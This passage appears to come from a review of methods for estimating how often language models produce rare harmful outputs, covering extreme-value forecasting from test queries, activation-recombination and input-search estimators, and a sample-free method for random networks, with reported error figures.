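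Jones and colleagues forecast failures that haven't yet occurred in testing. For each test query, they estimate the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a failure probability at or above it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for large n, −log Q(n) should fall by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more reductions of a third give a Q of about one in 460 at n = 10,000 and one in 60 at n = 100,000. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in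 the test set.

The main test used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the estimates for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, some with only 100 test queries, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

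In most of these tests, the method forecast the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and reported accurate forecasts for unseen queries. However, they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and deployment sets, so for nearly every unseen query, the test set contained another rewording of the same request.

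Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, enough to extrapolate from 1,000 queries to a million but not to a billion. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model.

### Estimating the rate from a model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate a failure's probability without finding any example of it. They fed random text from eight artificial distributions to small transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which the probability of this event was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model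 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events even once.

Their best method of this kind splits each activation vector from just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

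Wu and Hilton compared this with two importance-sampling methods that search for inputs producing the token. The table converts each method's mean squared error in log probability into a typical error factor. A factor of 10 means an estimate is typically ten times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
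| Recombining activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Input search, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Input search, positions together | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Input search was more accurate, but it can't estimate the probability of failures whose triggers are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Estimates from activations could also allow a new kind of training, in which gradient descent reduces the estimated probability of a failure without an example of it, provided the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters. With input search, reducing the estimate amounts to adversarial training.

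The table shows errors measured after a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. Input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high.

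Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. A probability of one in a billion then becomes a product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each easy to measure. The method was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more between tokens. Which method ranked higher depended on how heavily underestimates counted. When they counted much more than overestimates, recombining activations did better because its estimates were usually too high. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer estimates that are too high.

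*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no samples. It starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes the distribution of activations. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Wu and colleagues also used such estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

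They argue that this kind of training could make a model avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in training. So far, the method's guarantees cover only simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Extending them to trained networks is an open problem. Applying the method to a language model would also require a precise definition of the harmful event, perhaps based on another model's classification.
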